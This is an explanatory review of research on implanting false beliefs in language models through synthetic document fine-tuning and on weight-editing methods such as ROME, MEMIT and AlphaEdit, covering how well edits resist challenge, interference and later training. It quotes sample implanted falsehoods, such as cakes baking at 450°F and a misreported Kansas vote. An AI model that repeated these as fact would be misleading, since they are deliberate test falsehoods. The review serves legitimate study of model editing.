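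For synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF), a language model lists document types, generates ideas for each, then writes and revises the documents. They average about 500 tokens, and generating the 40,000 used for one fact cost $16 to $80. Slocum and colleagues mixed in 40,000 ordinary web pages and put a marker at the start of every synthetic document. Without them, a model trained on a false story about a drug might bring up the drug when someone asks for help with a novel. Even with these precautions, the trained models mentioned the implanted subject somewhat more often than the original did.

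### Using a fact and defending it

Slocum and colleagues tested how far the beliefs generalise by giving the models tasks that depend on a fact without mentioning it. One false fact was that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. A model might have to write code for a smart oven, describe a commercial bakery's safety rules or estimate what bakeries spend on maintaining their equipment. The last task is a Fermi estimate, a rough calculation built from several guesses. The false fact affects the estimate because hotter ovens wear out sooner. A judge model classified each answer as fitting the false fact or the truth, and the scores exclude ambiguous answers.

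Prompted models and SDF models both used the false facts in these tasks, although less so when the facts were egregious. Models edited with AlphaEdit mostly failed to use them. SDF models also gave answers consistent with the false facts in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean, even though the SDF documents were all in English.

When challenged, prompted models often gave up the false claim, while SDF models mostly kept it, except for some egregious facts. In one test, the system prompt warned the model that its recent training had included something false and told it to reason from first principles. In others, the model had to find the errors in a text that assumed the false fact, or debate Claude 4 Sonnet for four turns. After the warning, for example, the SDF model still reported that the Kansas amendment had passed by 52% to 48%, while the prompted and AlphaEdit models correctly said that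 voters had rejected it.

The debates test resistance to argument more than resistance to evidence. In the published debate about Kansas with the SDF model, Claude objects that such a narrow margin couldn't have changed the law so quickly, but it never states the real result. Evidence worked better than argument, and belief in the implanted facts fell substantially when a simulated web search described the truth in detail.

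Slocum and colleagues also ran the reverse test, in which the search gave the original model a detailed account of the false version. For most types of fact, this moved the original model about as far from the truth as the true account moved the SDF model back towards it. If SDF had left the old belief in place as an attractor, true evidence should have restored that belief more easily than false evidence displaced it in the original model. They found no such general asymmetry, although evidence this strong could hide a weak pull towards the old belief.

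Some implanted facts did not become beliefs in the sense used here, because they did not hold across tasks. One model used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems, but called the law false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. The weights seem to contain both answers, and the task determines which one the model gives.

More reasoning rarely brought back the old beliefs either. Slocum and colleagues implanted six of the facts in Qwen3-32B and had it reason for up to 1,200 tokens, with instructions to look for contradictions. The model switched between the true and false versions during its reasoning in at most 10% of cases. These switches were usually towards the true version for egregious facts and towards the false version for plausible ones. As in other experiments, the model may have kept its position only because its own earlier sentences acted as evidence.

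### Internal signs of belief do not measure resistance

Slocum and colleagues trained a probe on 200 true and false statements about ordinary subjects, such as whether an airline is a company, and applied it to the implanted facts. After either prompting or SDF, the probe mostly classified the false claim as true and the real fact as false, except on the most egregious claims. The prompted claims still gave way under challenge, so a "true" classification does not show that a belief will last. The probe measures the model's activations without testing how they respond to a disturbance.

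Slocum and colleagues also used a stricter probe, trained to find any direction that separates implanted falsehoods from the truth. They implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in Llama 3.1 8B and left another 20 subjects unedited. Each time, they trained the probe on 59 of the 60 subjects and tested it on the remaining one. The probe detected most of the false facts, but missed all of those dated after the cutoff and three of the five dated before it.

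The model may still believe the facts that the probe flagged. The synthetic documents contain far more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probe relied partly on features related to what is normal or conventional. The probe may therefore have detected the documents' style rather than disbelief. Slocum and colleagues conclude that SDF often implants genuine beliefs but fails for claims that contradict basic knowledge.

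### How many documents, and how varied

Belief usually appeared between 2,000 and 10,000 documents. By 10,000, Slocum and colleagues found strong belief in the subtle and before-cutoff facts on direct questions, while belief in the egregious facts kept increasing with more documents.

As with evidence and steering, a steady change in the log-odds could produce this threshold without an attractor. Suppose the log-odds of a false claim start at −5 and rise by 1 with every 1,000 documents. The claim's probability is then 1% after 500 documents, 5% after 2,000 and 99% after 10,000. If the log-odds start at −12, as they might for an egregious claim, the probability is only 12% after 10,000 documents but close to 100% after 40,000. Slocum and colleagues tried only four training set sizes, too few to distinguish this curve from a jump between basins.

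Models absorbed the belief more deeply when the training documents were more varied. Slocum and colleagues kept the total at 40,000 documents and changed the number of prompts used to generate them. At the lowest setting, every document was a paraphrase of the same description. More variety made little difference to models' answers to direct questions, but they used the claim much more often in indirect tasks. Similarly, Liang and colleagues found that models could recall the planted codes in new wordings only after training on many templates.

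Egregious facts also needed more distinct documents. When Slocum and colleagues held the amount of training fixed but used 2,000 distinct documents instead of 40,000, belief in one such fact fell from 80% to 50%, while belief in more plausible facts did not fall.

During training, the models did not seem to weigh the documents as evidence. Whether the documents mentioned famous people and institutions, invented ones or none made no difference. Stating at the top of each document that its contents were false lowered belief only in the egregious facts, although the models easily identified such documents as untrustworthy when asked. The documents' realism mattered much less than whether they stated the claim directly and were consistent with the underlying description.

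The belief did not take hold when researchers trained the model on chats that began with an instruction to pretend the claim was true. Once they removed the instruction, the model no longer believed the claim. Bayesian updating on testimony does not describe this kind of training well, because it would discount a document labeled as false. A simpler description is that training stores whatever helps the model predict the text, unless the model can predict it just by playing a role.

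### Training a model to accept facts from its prompt

SDF needs a new training run for every fact. Sutradhar and Roger instead tried to train one model that would believe any fact placed in a special tag in its prompt. Each training example opened with a false fact in the tag, followed by a document written as if the fact were true. They then tested the model on facts it had not seen in training.

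On simple questions, the share of Qwen3-8B's answers scored as belief was 9% before training, 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000. On questions about consequences and on Fermi estimates, the model came close to models given SDF on the particular fact. The evidence was less convincing for a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B. It acted on the tagged fact about 90% of the time, but at most 20% of the time without citing the prompt, so it was mostly following the tag.

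The beliefs were weaker when a user objected. Sutradhar and Roger first asked the model whether the tagged claim was accurate. They then objected twice, saying first that reliable sources contradicted its answer, and then that they had checked authoritative references and it should correct itself. A belief counted as held only if the model asserted it at the start and after both objections. One model insisted throughout that Netflix was founded in 1998, a year too late. Across 200 such conversations, the prompt-conditioned model kept its belief more often than an ordinary prompted model, but less often than models that had received SDF on the same fact.

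This weakness did not show up in the trained model's activations. Sutradhar and Roger used a Jacobian lens, a tool that translates activations from the middle of the network into words the model is disposed to produce, and counted words such as "false" and "wrong". These words were common when the original model read a false fact in its prompt, but in the trained model they were about as rare as for true facts.

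Facts dated after the model's training cutoff were among the least robust. The model had no older belief to return to, so the pull of an old attractor can't explain this. According to Sutradhar and Roger, the model attributes such a fact to its context because it knows nothing else about the event. If so, a user who disputes the fact is disputing its only source. Similarly, the coin beliefs that Li and colleagues created by steering had no earlier tosses to support them, and they gave way to new tosses.

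Further training that rewarded the model for not citing the prompt made its beliefs hold up better against objections, though still not as well as beliefs instilled by SDF. This result fits the same explanation, unless the model only learned not to mention the prompt.

One clear advantage of prompt conditioning is that the model kept most of its ability to distinguish real things from invented ones, such as the "Ondari River". SDF on a single fact made models worse at this. Anyone who uses SDF to correct a belief should therefore check what else the model has started to accept as real.

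### Why the old answer returns after an edit

Locate-then-edit methods were designed to change single facts, but even these edits can appear to work perfectly and then fail when the prompt changes. Xie and colleagues call an edit superficial if the model gives the new answer to the question alone but the old answer when certain text precedes it. In their example, an edited Llama 3 8B names Donald Trump as the US president, but names Joe Biden again if the prompt begins by asking whether Biden is the president.

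The three kinds of opening text were a Wikipedia summary about the old answer, the old answer repeated, and a question containing it. When the model received only the plain question, it gave the new answer every time with all four methods in the table.

| Method | Old answer after a Wikipedia summary | Old answer after repetition | Old answer after a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 55% | 62% | 38% |
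| MEMIT | 53% | 40% | 37% |
| AlphaEdit | 73% | 68% | 35% |
| Fine-tuning | 49% | 31% | 29% |

These rates are probably higher than a random sample of edits would give, because Xie and colleagues built the test set from cases that had already met their definition of a superficial edit.

They copied activations from the run with the opening text into the run without it to find where the old answer returns. Activations copied at the last token of the subject's name had an effect in the early layers, where they mainly suppressed the new answer. Activations copied at the last token of the prompt had an effect in the later layers, where they made the old answer more probable than the new one. Some late attention layers raised the old answer's probability, while the MLPs lowered it.

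Xie and colleagues then switched off the attention heads that promoted the old answer most. In Llama 3 8B edited with ROME, this lowered the old answer's probability from 57% to 36% and raised the new answer's from 16% to 21%. The old answer remained more likely than the new one in all six combinations of model and editing method that they tested, so other components also promote the old answer.

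They interpret the heads as places that encode the original knowledge, but the heads could also be copying. All three kinds of opening text contain the old answer, and attention can move a name from one part of the prompt to another. GPT-2 answered "Chicago" after reading that the Eiffel Tower is not in Chicago, even though it had no old belief about Chicago to recover. A useful control would repeat a third answer, such as "Madrid", in the opening text instead of the old one. If the edited model says "Madrid" after reading that text as often as it says "Paris" after reading "Paris", copying is enough to explain the result.

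An earlier experiment suggests that copying isn't the whole explanation. Ma and colleagues put a Wikipedia profile of the subject, with the old answer removed, before the question. A Llama model edited with ROME still gave the old answer in 26% of responses and gave the new one in 56%. With MEMIT, the figures were 15% and 81%. When a pronoun replaced the subject's name in the question, the ROME-edited model gave the old answer more often than the new one (35% against 21%). The model could have inferred some of these answers, since a profile of the Eiffel Tower contains many clues that it stands in France. But the pronoun result also fits an edit that depends on the subject's name and leaves other ways of retrieving the old fact intact.

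The old answer could return after an edit because its basin survived or because the model also stores the fact at a second site. In a basin, a state that has moved part of the way towards "Paris" continues there by itself. With a second site, the old answer appears when a cue activates the components that still produce it, even if the state has no tendency to return. The results of Xie and colleagues favour the second explanation. They found that other components write the old answer into the last position, and that removing some of these components weakens that answer. The reversal also affects the first word of the answer, so it doesn't depend on generated text being fed back into the model.

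Pushing the edited model's activation part of the way from "Rome" to "Paris", with no opening text, would help show whether the old answer has a basin or is just stored at a second site. If small pushes die out and slightly larger ones carry the model to "Paris", the old answer has a basin. If the old answer returns only when the prompt contains a cue, a second storage site is enough to explain it.

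The second-site explanation may also account for the greater robustness of SDF. ROME makes a rank-one change to a single matrix, while adapters usually change many matrices. SDF's varied documents also train the model in many of the contexts that might otherwise elicit the old answer. Slocum and colleagues found that even rank-one adapters could implant strong beliefs, though they needed ten passes through the documents instead of one, so a low-rank change doesn't have to be shallow. Running the tests of Xie and colleagues on an SDF model would show whether its late attention heads still promote the old answer.

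### Do entrenched facts resist more?

The attractor and Bayesian accounts both predict that entrenched facts are harder to change. But "entrenched" can mean that a fact appeared often in training, that the model gives it a high probability, or that it fits with many other things the model treats as true.

The location of the Eiffel Tower is entrenched in all three senses. A telephone number from a widely copied advertisement may appear often in training and be easy to recall, but almost nothing else depends on it. The statement that 7,381,905 is odd may never have appeared in training, but what the model has learned about numbers supports it.

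Slocum and colleagues provide the best evidence on confidence. Before training, they measured the probability that the model gave to the false option in two-way questions. This probability explained about 60% of the variation between the 24 facts on most measures of belief after SDF. Asking the model to rate each claim's plausibility is convenient but predicted the outcome less well, so the probabilities are a better way to predict whether a correction will hold.

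The 60% figure probably overstates how well confidence predicts resistance, because a claim the model already partly accepts will score well after training even if training adds little. This applies especially to the after-cutoff facts, where the real events were often surprising and the original model tended to favour the false version. The change in log-odds for a given number of documents would be a better measure of resistance.

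Egregious claims take more documents, and more varied ones, to implant. The model often stops believing them when it has to criticise them, and repeating the claim in the system prompt after SDF significantly weakened its belief. These claims contradict many of the model's other beliefs, which suggests that consistency matters. But the model also gives them a low probability from the start, so comparing the four grades of claim can't separate the effect of consistency from that of initial confidence.

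The peer-pressure results of Xu and colleagues come closer to separating the effects of consistency and confidence. Among facts that a model always answered correctly, those with well-known neighbours resisted pressure better, so consistency seems to add resistance beyond that from confidence as measured by repeated answers.

The evidence on whether frequently seen facts are harder to edit is indirect. In 2024, Ma and colleagues reported that models memorize popular knowledge better and recall it more easily, but that this knowledge is harder to edit robustly. They measured popularity by frequency, by connections to other knowledge and by how often subject and answer occur together, and they attribute the difficulty to the connections. The result may therefore depend more on a fact's connections to other facts than on how often it appeared in training.

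An experiment with invented facts could separate the effects of confidence, frequency and consistency. A researcher could train a model on codes for invented entities, repeating some codes ten times and others a thousand times. For half of each group, the training data would also include facts that depend on the code, such as which locker it opens. The researcher would then select codes to which the model assigns equal probability and measure how much further training it takes to change each one. If the codes repeated a thousand times take more training to change, frequency matters beyond confidence. If the codes with dependent facts take more training to change, then consistency with other facts matters beyond confidence.

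### Popular facts are easier to damage by accident

A fact that is hard to edit on purpose may still be easy to damage by editing another. In *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a graph of 432,562 facts from Wikipedia, linking two facts if they share a subject or an answer. They trained four models, with 2 to 31 billion parameters, on false updates, such as that Lyon is the capital of France. They then retested each model on facts up to five links from the updated one that it had gotten right before the training.

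Across about 139,000 pairs of an updated fact and a nearby one, roughly 36% of the nearby facts changed from right to wrong. Popular facts changed more often than rare ones in all four models. Updating a popular fact also tended to do more damage to nearby facts, most clearly in Qwen3.5-9B. Confusion between similar names explains little of this damage. Nearby facts changed in 64% of the pairs whose entities had nearly identical names, but those pairs made up less than 1% of the total.

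This may not contradict the prediction that entrenched facts resist more, because Zhang and colleagues count a fact as popular if many other facts in the graph have the same answer, whether or not the fact itself is well known. An obscure novelist's French nationality would be popular in this sense, because "France" is the answer to many questions. Training a model to stop giving a common answer to one question may make it less likely to give that answer to others. That effect would be weak evidence of how firmly the model holds each fact.

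The selection of facts could also explain part of the difference. The study included only facts that the model had answered correctly, and common answers are easier to guess. Suppose a model knows 60 of 100 facts whose answer is "English" and guesses half of the other 40 correctly. It also knows 60 of 100 facts with rare answers, but guesses none of the other 40. If an update breaks 10% of the known facts and half of the correct guesses, the "English" group loses 16 of its 80 correct answers (20%) and the rare group loses 6 of 60 (10%), even though the model holds the known facts equally firmly in both groups. Comparing facts to which the model had given equal probability would reduce this problem, and asking the same questions about invented people would show which answers the model gives by default.

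Zhang and colleagues reduced the damage by training the model to keep its original answers about a small set of popular facts during the update. Using popular facts protected other facts better than using facts chosen without regard to popularity or for their similarity to the update. Someone who corrects a model's belief about one capital city should therefore retest other questions that have the same answer, including those that seem unrelated to the correction.

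## Many edits: interference and collapse

Every edit changes weights that earlier edits and unrelated facts also depend on, so damage can accumulate. An overloaded Hopfield network loses its memories all at once, whereas linear lookup in an MLP should lose accuracy gradually as errors add up. Edited models have shown both sudden and gradual loss, depending largely on the editing method.

### How leaks add up

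Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, worked out what happens when someone applies ROME's formula n times. Each edit leaks to another fact in proportion to the overlap between their keys. After n edits, the MLP's output for fact j has changed by

Σᵢ p(i, j) δᵢ

where δᵢ is the change that edit i makes to its own output and p(i, j) is the share that leaks to fact j. For a fact the model knew before editing, the sum covers all n edits. For an edited fact, it covers only the later ones. After 100 edits, the first has received 99 leaks and the last none, so the oldest edits should fail first. Hopfield networks with bounded weights also lose their oldest memories first, so the order of failure doesn't distinguish attractors from lookup.

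The sum depends on whether the leaks cancel. Suppose 100 edits each leak about 5% of their size to the output for the Eiffel Tower. If the leaks have random signs, they add up to about √100 × 0.05 = 0.5, or half the size of one edit. If they all point the same way, they add up to 100 × 0.05 = 5, or five times the size of one edit. The leaks would equal one full edit after about 400 edits in the random case and 20 in the aligned case.

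Hu and colleagues say that interference accumulates linearly, but this is true only when the leaks from different edits align. That happens when the keys overlap with the same sign and the edits also change the output in similar directions. Edits that move many French landmarks to Rome could meet both conditions, while leaks from edits about unrelated subjects should mostly cancel.

Hu and colleagues measured how much keys overlap in practice by computing p for every pair of 128 facts that 11 models all complete correctly. The models came from the GPT-2, GPT-J, Pythia and Llama families and had up to 13 billion parameters. Every layer of every model had some overlap. Most values were close to zero, but a few were large. Larger models generally had less overlap, and later layers had more. Hu and colleagues attribute the overlap to superposition, in which a network represents more features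 than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are not quite perpendicular.

The largest overlaps may come from shared final tokens rather than related knowledge. In the first layer of GPT-J, p is 1.00 for Vladimir Mayakovsky and Vladimir Bukovsky, both native speakers of Russian, as well as for Patrick Rambaud and Pierre Trabaud, and for Windows 8.1 and Mac OS X 10.1. Hu and colleagues conclude that the model ties related knowledge together, so that changing Mayakovsky's native language to French would also change Bukovsky's. But the names in each pair probably end in the same token. GPT-J runs attention and the MLP in parallel in each layer, so its first MLP receives only the current token and computes the same key for both names. This would also explain why the values drop from 1.00 straight to 0.13. ROME normally edits a later layer, where attention has already brought in the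 rest of the name.

If the keys of two facts overlap at all, editing one fact with ROME's formula also changes the output for the other. A method that considers several facts together can avoid this, because two keys with a cosine of 0.2 can still map to any two values. But the keys in Llama-3.1-8B have 14,336 dimensions, so a weight matrix can set the outputs of at most 14,336 keys independently. Once the keys of known facts span all those dimensions, every edit must disturb some of them, though perhaps too little to change an answer.

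*TANSAR* (Abdulla, Mahmud and colleagues, 2026) measured how such disturbances grow in a simulated linear memory with 1,024-dimensional keys. The mean squared crosstalk for n stored pairs is (n − 1)μ², where μ is the root-mean-square cosine between keys. The correct value has a squared length of 1. The table compares random keys with keys grouped into 64 topics.

| Stored pairs | Squared crosstalk, random keys | Squared crosstalk, grouped keys | Correct recall, grouped keys |
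|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.25 | 1.13 | 100% |
| 1,024 | 1.00 | 4.20 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 4.00 | 17.30 | 99.5% |

The error rises steadily with load, without any jumps. With 4,096 grouped keys, the crosstalk vector is about four times as long as the correct value, yet recall is almost perfect. This is because the crosstalk spreads over many dimensions, and recall only requires the correct value to be the stored value closest to the output. A linear memory can therefore build up a lot of hidden error before its answers change.

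### What a single edit can damage

Even one edit can corrupt a closely related fact. *Diagnosing Hidden Instabilities in Model Editing via Uncertainty Quantification* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an edit that made a model answer that the basketball player Klay Thompson had changed teams. Before the edit, the model answered that his teammate Steph Curry had played only for the Golden State Warriors. Afterwards, it answered that Curry had won a championship with the Toronto Raptors. The edit still scored a perfect 1.0 for success and for locality, the share of unrelated answers that stay the same. Gu and colleagues point out that such scores are typically based on only the first token of an answer, so they miss later errors.

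To detect these errors, they reworded each question, sampled several answers and measured how much the answers varied. A single edit with ROME, MEMIT or AlphaEdit increased this variation by 12% to 86% in every model and dataset they tested. But IKE, which supplies the new fact in the prompt without changing the weights, also increased it by 16% to 79%, so interference in the weights can't be the whole explanation. Contradicting something the model knows may be enough to make its answers less consistent.

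Human judges also gave lower grades after editing, in a small test with 20 main questions. But the average grades for the main questions before editing ranged from 3.05 to 3.90 out of 5 across the three methods. These should have been equal if the model and questions were the same, so the grades are a poor basis for ranking the methods.

Gu and colleagues argue that least-squares methods such as ROME cannot avoid this conflict. They penalized disturbing five protected entities, and as they strengthened the penalty, the number of steps needed for an edit rose from 21 to 371. With a still stronger penalty, the edit didn't converge within 1,000 steps. But five entities take up only a few of the more than 10,000 key dimensions, so a change that leaves them untouched almost certainly exists, and the result shows that this procedure has trouble finding it.

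### When an edit distorts the map

In *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) studied what an edit does to the geometry of a model's activations. They invented a world of 2,048 entities arranged in three different circular orders. Each entity has eight facts per order, naming its neighbours up to four places away in either direction, for a total of 49,152 facts.

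Nishi and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on sequences that followed these links from one entity to the next. The model correctly recalled 94% to 99% of the facts, depending on the circular order, and correctly answered 79% to 94% of new questions that combined two links. When they plotted its activations in two dimensions, the entities formed a ring in the right order.

They then used ROME to replace one correct answer with an entity one to four places away. To measure the distortion, they calculated the distances between all pairs of entities before and after the edit:

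R = ‖D_after − D_before‖ / ‖D_before‖

| Places between old and new answer | Distortion R | Change in recall of other facts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 | −2 points |
| 2 | 21.9 | −67 points |
| 3 | 26.2 | about −75 points |
| 4 | 27.9 | about −75 points |

Nishi and colleagues call this damage representation shattering. Even edits that corrected one of the model's mistakes lowered recall by about 22 points on average. Among these edits, the amount of distortion accounted for about 90% of the variation in lost accuracy.

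The threshold-like jump between one place and two doesn't necessarily mark the edge of a basin. ROME adjusts the new value until the new answer is the most likely output, and a more distant answer may simply require a much larger change. The distortion score also doesn't distinguish a broken ring from a larger one, since R would be 1 if an edit doubled every distance and left the ring intact. The plots are therefore important evidence, and they do show rings losing their order.

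One edit does much less damage in a larger model. In Llama-2-7B, Gu and colleagues found that a single ROME edit left 98% of unrelated answers unchanged by the standard score. Nishi and colleagues used MEMIT to make 36 calendar edits to Llama 3 8B, such as one placing August instead of September eight months after January. As they increased the error in these edits from one month to three, the model's ring of months became more distorted and its score on a general reasoning test gradually fell. They report similar results for Mamba, a type of language model that doesn't use attention. The drop in general reasoning is better evidence that the damage spread, since edits involving all twelve months would be expected to distort the ring somewhat.

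These experiments show that facts share internal structure and that editing one can damage others. They aren't evidence of attractor basins, because they don't test whether a disturbed state returns to where it was.

### Reducing the leaks

How much an edit leaks depends on how much two keys overlap and on what the edit adds to the output. AlphaEdit reduces the overlap with null-space projection. It applies the change ΔP instead of Δ, where P is a projection that removes the key directions ordinary text uses. If a key k lies entirely in those directions, Pk = 0 and the edit doesn't change its output.

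Suppose keys have three dimensions, ordinary text uses only the first two, and the fact to be edited has the key (0.6, 0, 0.8). The edit can use the third dimension alone, where a weight of 1.25 applies it at full strength (0.8 × 1.25 = 1). Ordinary keys have a zero there, so the edit doesn't affect them. But a key with 0.4 in the third dimension receives the edit at half strength. As edits accumulate, they increasingly have to share the directions that ordinary text doesn't use, so AlphaEdit also includes a term that limits the disturbance to earlier edits.

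Real text uses every direction at least a little, so AlphaEdit needs a cutoff for which directions count as unused. Gu and colleagues found that AlphaEdit protected fewer than 20 of more than 10,000 dimensions. Those may be the most heavily used ones, but edits could still affect other knowledge through the rest.

Cao, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *On the Superimposed Noise Accumulation Problem in Sequential Knowledge Editing*, confirmed that AlphaEdit leaks much less between edits than MEMIT does in GPT-2 XL. Its performance still fell significantly as the number of edits grew. They therefore developed DeltaEdit, which also controls what each edit adds to the output. They write an edit as αᵢβᵢᵀ, so that a key k receives

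(βᵢ·k)αᵢ

The vector β determines how strongly the key triggers the edit, and α determines what the edit adds. If the α vectors of different edits are perpendicular, their leaks can't reinforce one another. In the earlier example, 100 leaks of 0.05 would then add up to 0.5, instead of the 5 they reach when aligned.

DeltaEdit imposes this constraint only when earlier edits already disturb the new fact unusually strongly, and it leaves at least a quarter of the output dimensions free for the new edit. Cao and colleagues report a 16.8% improvement over the strongest earlier method. One drawback is that two edits with the same new answer would normally use similar α vectors, so the constraint can force the second edit to produce "Rome" less directly.

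### Is there a threshold?

Cao and colleagues describe 2024 research showing that repeated edits lower success rates and degrade the model. Some researchers blamed excessive changes to the weights, while others blamed matrices that had come to amplify some directions far more than others. In *Rebuilding ROME* (2024), Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli traced sudden collapses under ROME to irregularities in its code, and a corrected version avoided them, so not every early collapse reflected a limit of the model's memory.

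Fang, Xie and Ran (2026) report more recent curves in *HoReN*, where they edited thousands of question-and-answer facts into Llama-3.1-8B, one after another. The table compares AlphaEdit with UltraEdit, another method that changes the weights directly. Success is the share of answer tokens the model gets right on the edited questions.

| Edits | AlphaEdit: success | AlphaEdit: unrelated answers unchanged | UltraEdit: success | UltraEdit: unrelated answers unchanged |
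|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 98% | 88% | 91% | 69% |
| 1,000 | 97% | 74% | 88% | 54% |
| 2,000 | 95% | 65% | 87% | 53% |
| 5,000 | 18% | 3% | 86% | 45% |
| 10,000 | 21% | 2% | 86% | 42% |

AlphaEdit collapsed between 2,000 and 5,000 edits, but Fang and colleagues took no measurements in between. UltraEdit declined slowly over the whole range, so the model's size alone doesn't set the limit. Overload could still explain the collapse, because the capacity of a Hopfield network also depends on the learning rule.

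The results also depend on which facts are edited. On a second dataset, AlphaEdit still had 80% success after 3,000 edits. But on that dataset's locality test, which asks other questions about the edited subjects, only 17% of answers were unchanged. We would expect this if overlapping keys cause the damage.

ROME's success rate on Llama-3.1-8B was 4% after 100 edits. On Qwen2.5-7B, it fell from 51% after 100 edits to 30% after 500 and 19% after 1,000. Ordinary crosstalk can't easily explain the early collapse in Llama, because by the earlier estimate of √(n/d), the leaks from 100 unrelated edits should add up to only about 8% of one edit.

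AlphaEdit's curve is closer to what gradual crosstalk could produce. Its unrelated answers were already getting worse well before the edited ones failed. Small errors can accumulate in this way and then cause a sudden drop in accuracy. Suppose the correct answer leads each of 1,000 rivals by 1 point, and edits add independent random errors to those leads. If the typical error grows with the square root of the number of edits, the results might look like this:

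| Edits | Typical error | Chance that the correct answer still wins |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.2 | more than 99.9% |
| 4,500 | 0.3 | 65% |
| 8,000 | 0.4 | 0.2% |

The error only doubles, but accuracy falls from nearly perfect to almost zero. Similarly, Cao and colleagues measured the accumulated noise inside GPT-2 XL and Llama 3 8B and found that edit success fell sharply once the noise passed a certain level. Hu and colleagues found that GPT-J's confidence in unrelated facts gradually declined as they edited it with ROME. The best explanation is that error accumulates inside the model and accuracy drops sharply once the error passes a threshold.

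Feedback between edits could make the drop steeper, because each new edit starts from activations that earlier edits have changed. Gu and colleagues found that the vectors MEMIT computes for its edits grow rapidly over a sequence of edits and become far longer than normal activations. This feedback affects how the next memory is written, whereas in a Hopfield network the feedback occurs during recall, when wrong units cause more errors.

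A researcher could separate these explanations by computing every edit on the original model, adding them all at once and comparing the result with editing in sequence. If the combined edits work and the sequence fails, the cause is feedback during writing. Testing the model after every 100 edits between 2,000 and 5,000 would show how sharp the drop is, and scoring old and new edits separately would show whether they fail together.

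The choice of score also affects how bad a collapse looks. Cao and colleagues found that after a long sequence of ROME edits in GPT-2 XL, the new answer was the model's top prediction only 0.5% of the time, but it was more probable than the old answer 54% of the time.

### Overload, blends and overwriting

An attractor network can fail in several ways, and calling them all "collapse" makes it unclear which remedy would help. Storing more memories than the network can hold can cause catastrophic interference, but new learning can also destroy old memories when the network has room for both.

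| Failure | What happens in an attractor network | How to recognise it after editing |
|---|---|---|
| Overload | Crosstalk overwhelms the signal because the network stores too many patterns. | The edits fail even when the method writes them all together. |
| Blended answers | A few similar patterns merge, or several patterns form a new stable state. | The model gives a third answer that mixes stored facts and survives small disturbances. |
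| Catastrophic interference without overload | New learning destroys old memories although the network could hold both. | The edits work when written together, but later edits destroy earlier ones when written in sequence. |

AlphaEdit's collapse could be overload or catastrophic interference, and the published curves aren't enough to tell which. The claim that Curry won a title with Toronto looks like a blend of basketball facts, but it is a single example, and nobody has tested whether the answer is stable.

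Abdulla and colleagues used another simulation to isolate a separate problem, the conflict between an old fact and its replacement. They stored about 3,450 associations, including 450 edits and the outdated facts those edits replaced. Each question took two to four steps to answer, and about 45% involved an edit.

The linear memory answered only 2% of questions correctly. A modern Hopfield update answered 76% to 78% correctly when β, which controls how strongly the update favours the most similar memory, was moderate or high. But on questions involving an edit, it was right only 45% to 50% of the time, and nearly all its errors came from using outdated facts. With the outdated facts deleted, it answered every question correctly. When β was too low, the update averaged over nearly all the memories, and accuracy was 0.1%.

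Better retrieval therefore reduced crosstalk but couldn't separate an old fact from a new one, because their keys were almost identical. This supports the earlier theoretical result that a correction works better if it also weakens the old memory.

### Does HoReN work because of attractors?

Fang and colleagues' method, HoReN, uses a Hopfield update to find the right edit in a real language model. It leaves the model's weights unchanged and stores each edit as a key and a value. The key is the average activation over the later part of the prompt, scaled to length 1. The value is a vector trained to produce the new answer.

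When a question arrives, HoReN computes its key q in the same way. It then takes a softmax-weighted average of the stored keys, scales this to length 1 to get q_new, and moves q slightly towards it:

q ← normalise(0.9q + 0.1q_new)

If the cosine similarity between the result and the closest stored key is above a threshold (0.85 for Llama-3.1-8B), HoReN adds that key's value to the layer's output. Otherwise, the model runs as usual.

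After 50,000 edits, Llama-3.1-8B still gave the new answer at least 99% of the time for the original questions and 91% for reworded ones. About 89% of unrelated answers were unchanged. Fang and colleagues tested the parts of the method separately after 1,000 edits:

| Matching method | Success on reworded questions | Unrelated answers unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between unscaled activations | 7% | 100% |
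| Cosine similarity | 33% | 100% |
| Cosine similarity and one Hopfield step | 93% | 99% |
| Hopfield step without scaling to length 1 | 75% | 7% |

Normalised matching adds 26 percentage points, and the Hopfield step adds another 60. The gain comes from a single step, not from letting the state settle into an attractor. With four steps, only about 60% of unrelated answers were unchanged, and with eight or more, only about 7% were. Repeated updates pull every question, even unrelated ones, towards the stored edits.

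The single Hopfield step may help mainly by making the threshold easier to pass. Suppose a reworded question has a cosine of 0.82 with the right key, and nearly all of the softmax weight falls on that key. One step raises the cosine to 0.852, just above the threshold. The closest key was already the right one, so the step has the same effect as a slightly lower threshold. Fang and colleagues kept the threshold fixed when they compared the methods, so they did not test cosine matching alone at its best threshold. If that control also reaches about 93% without changing unrelated answers, the Hopfield step isn't needed.

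HoReN also avoids interference in the weights by not changing them, so the old belief is still there when a question fails to match a stored key. A question can also match a key it shouldn't. After 1,000 edits on the dataset that tests questions about the same subjects as the edits, HoReN left only 65% of those answers unchanged, compared with 19% for AlphaEdit.

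## Later training and corrections meant to last

A correction that survives challenges and thousands of other edits can still disappear when someone trains the model for another purpose. Companies often fine-tune a model after correcting it, say to make it follow instructions or answer legal questions, and this changes the weights that store the correction. If the old belief is an attractor in weight space, training on unrelated text should gradually bring it back.

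### How fast edits fade

In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2026) made up to 10,000 edits in each of four models and then trained the models on other tasks, mostly multiple-choice reasoning questions. Training either changed all the weights or added small adapters. The table shows how often three of the models gave the new answer after 1,000 edits.

| Model | Editing method | Before training | After training adapters | After training all weights |
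|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | MEMIT | 99% | 85% | 99% |
| GPT-J | AlphaEdit | 99% | 82–85% | 99% |
| GPT-2 XL | MEMIT | 78% | 44–45% | 81% |
| GPT-2 XL | AlphaEdit | 93% | 55% | 25% |
| Llama-2-7B | MEMIT | 51% | 46–47% | 10% |
| Llama-2-7B | AlphaEdit | 93% | 50–52% | 24% |

Cheng and colleagues conclude that training all the weights removes more edits than training adapters does. That is true on average, but the average combines a loss of about 5% in GPT-J with one of 74% in Llama-2-7B, so we can't predict from these results how a new model would behave.

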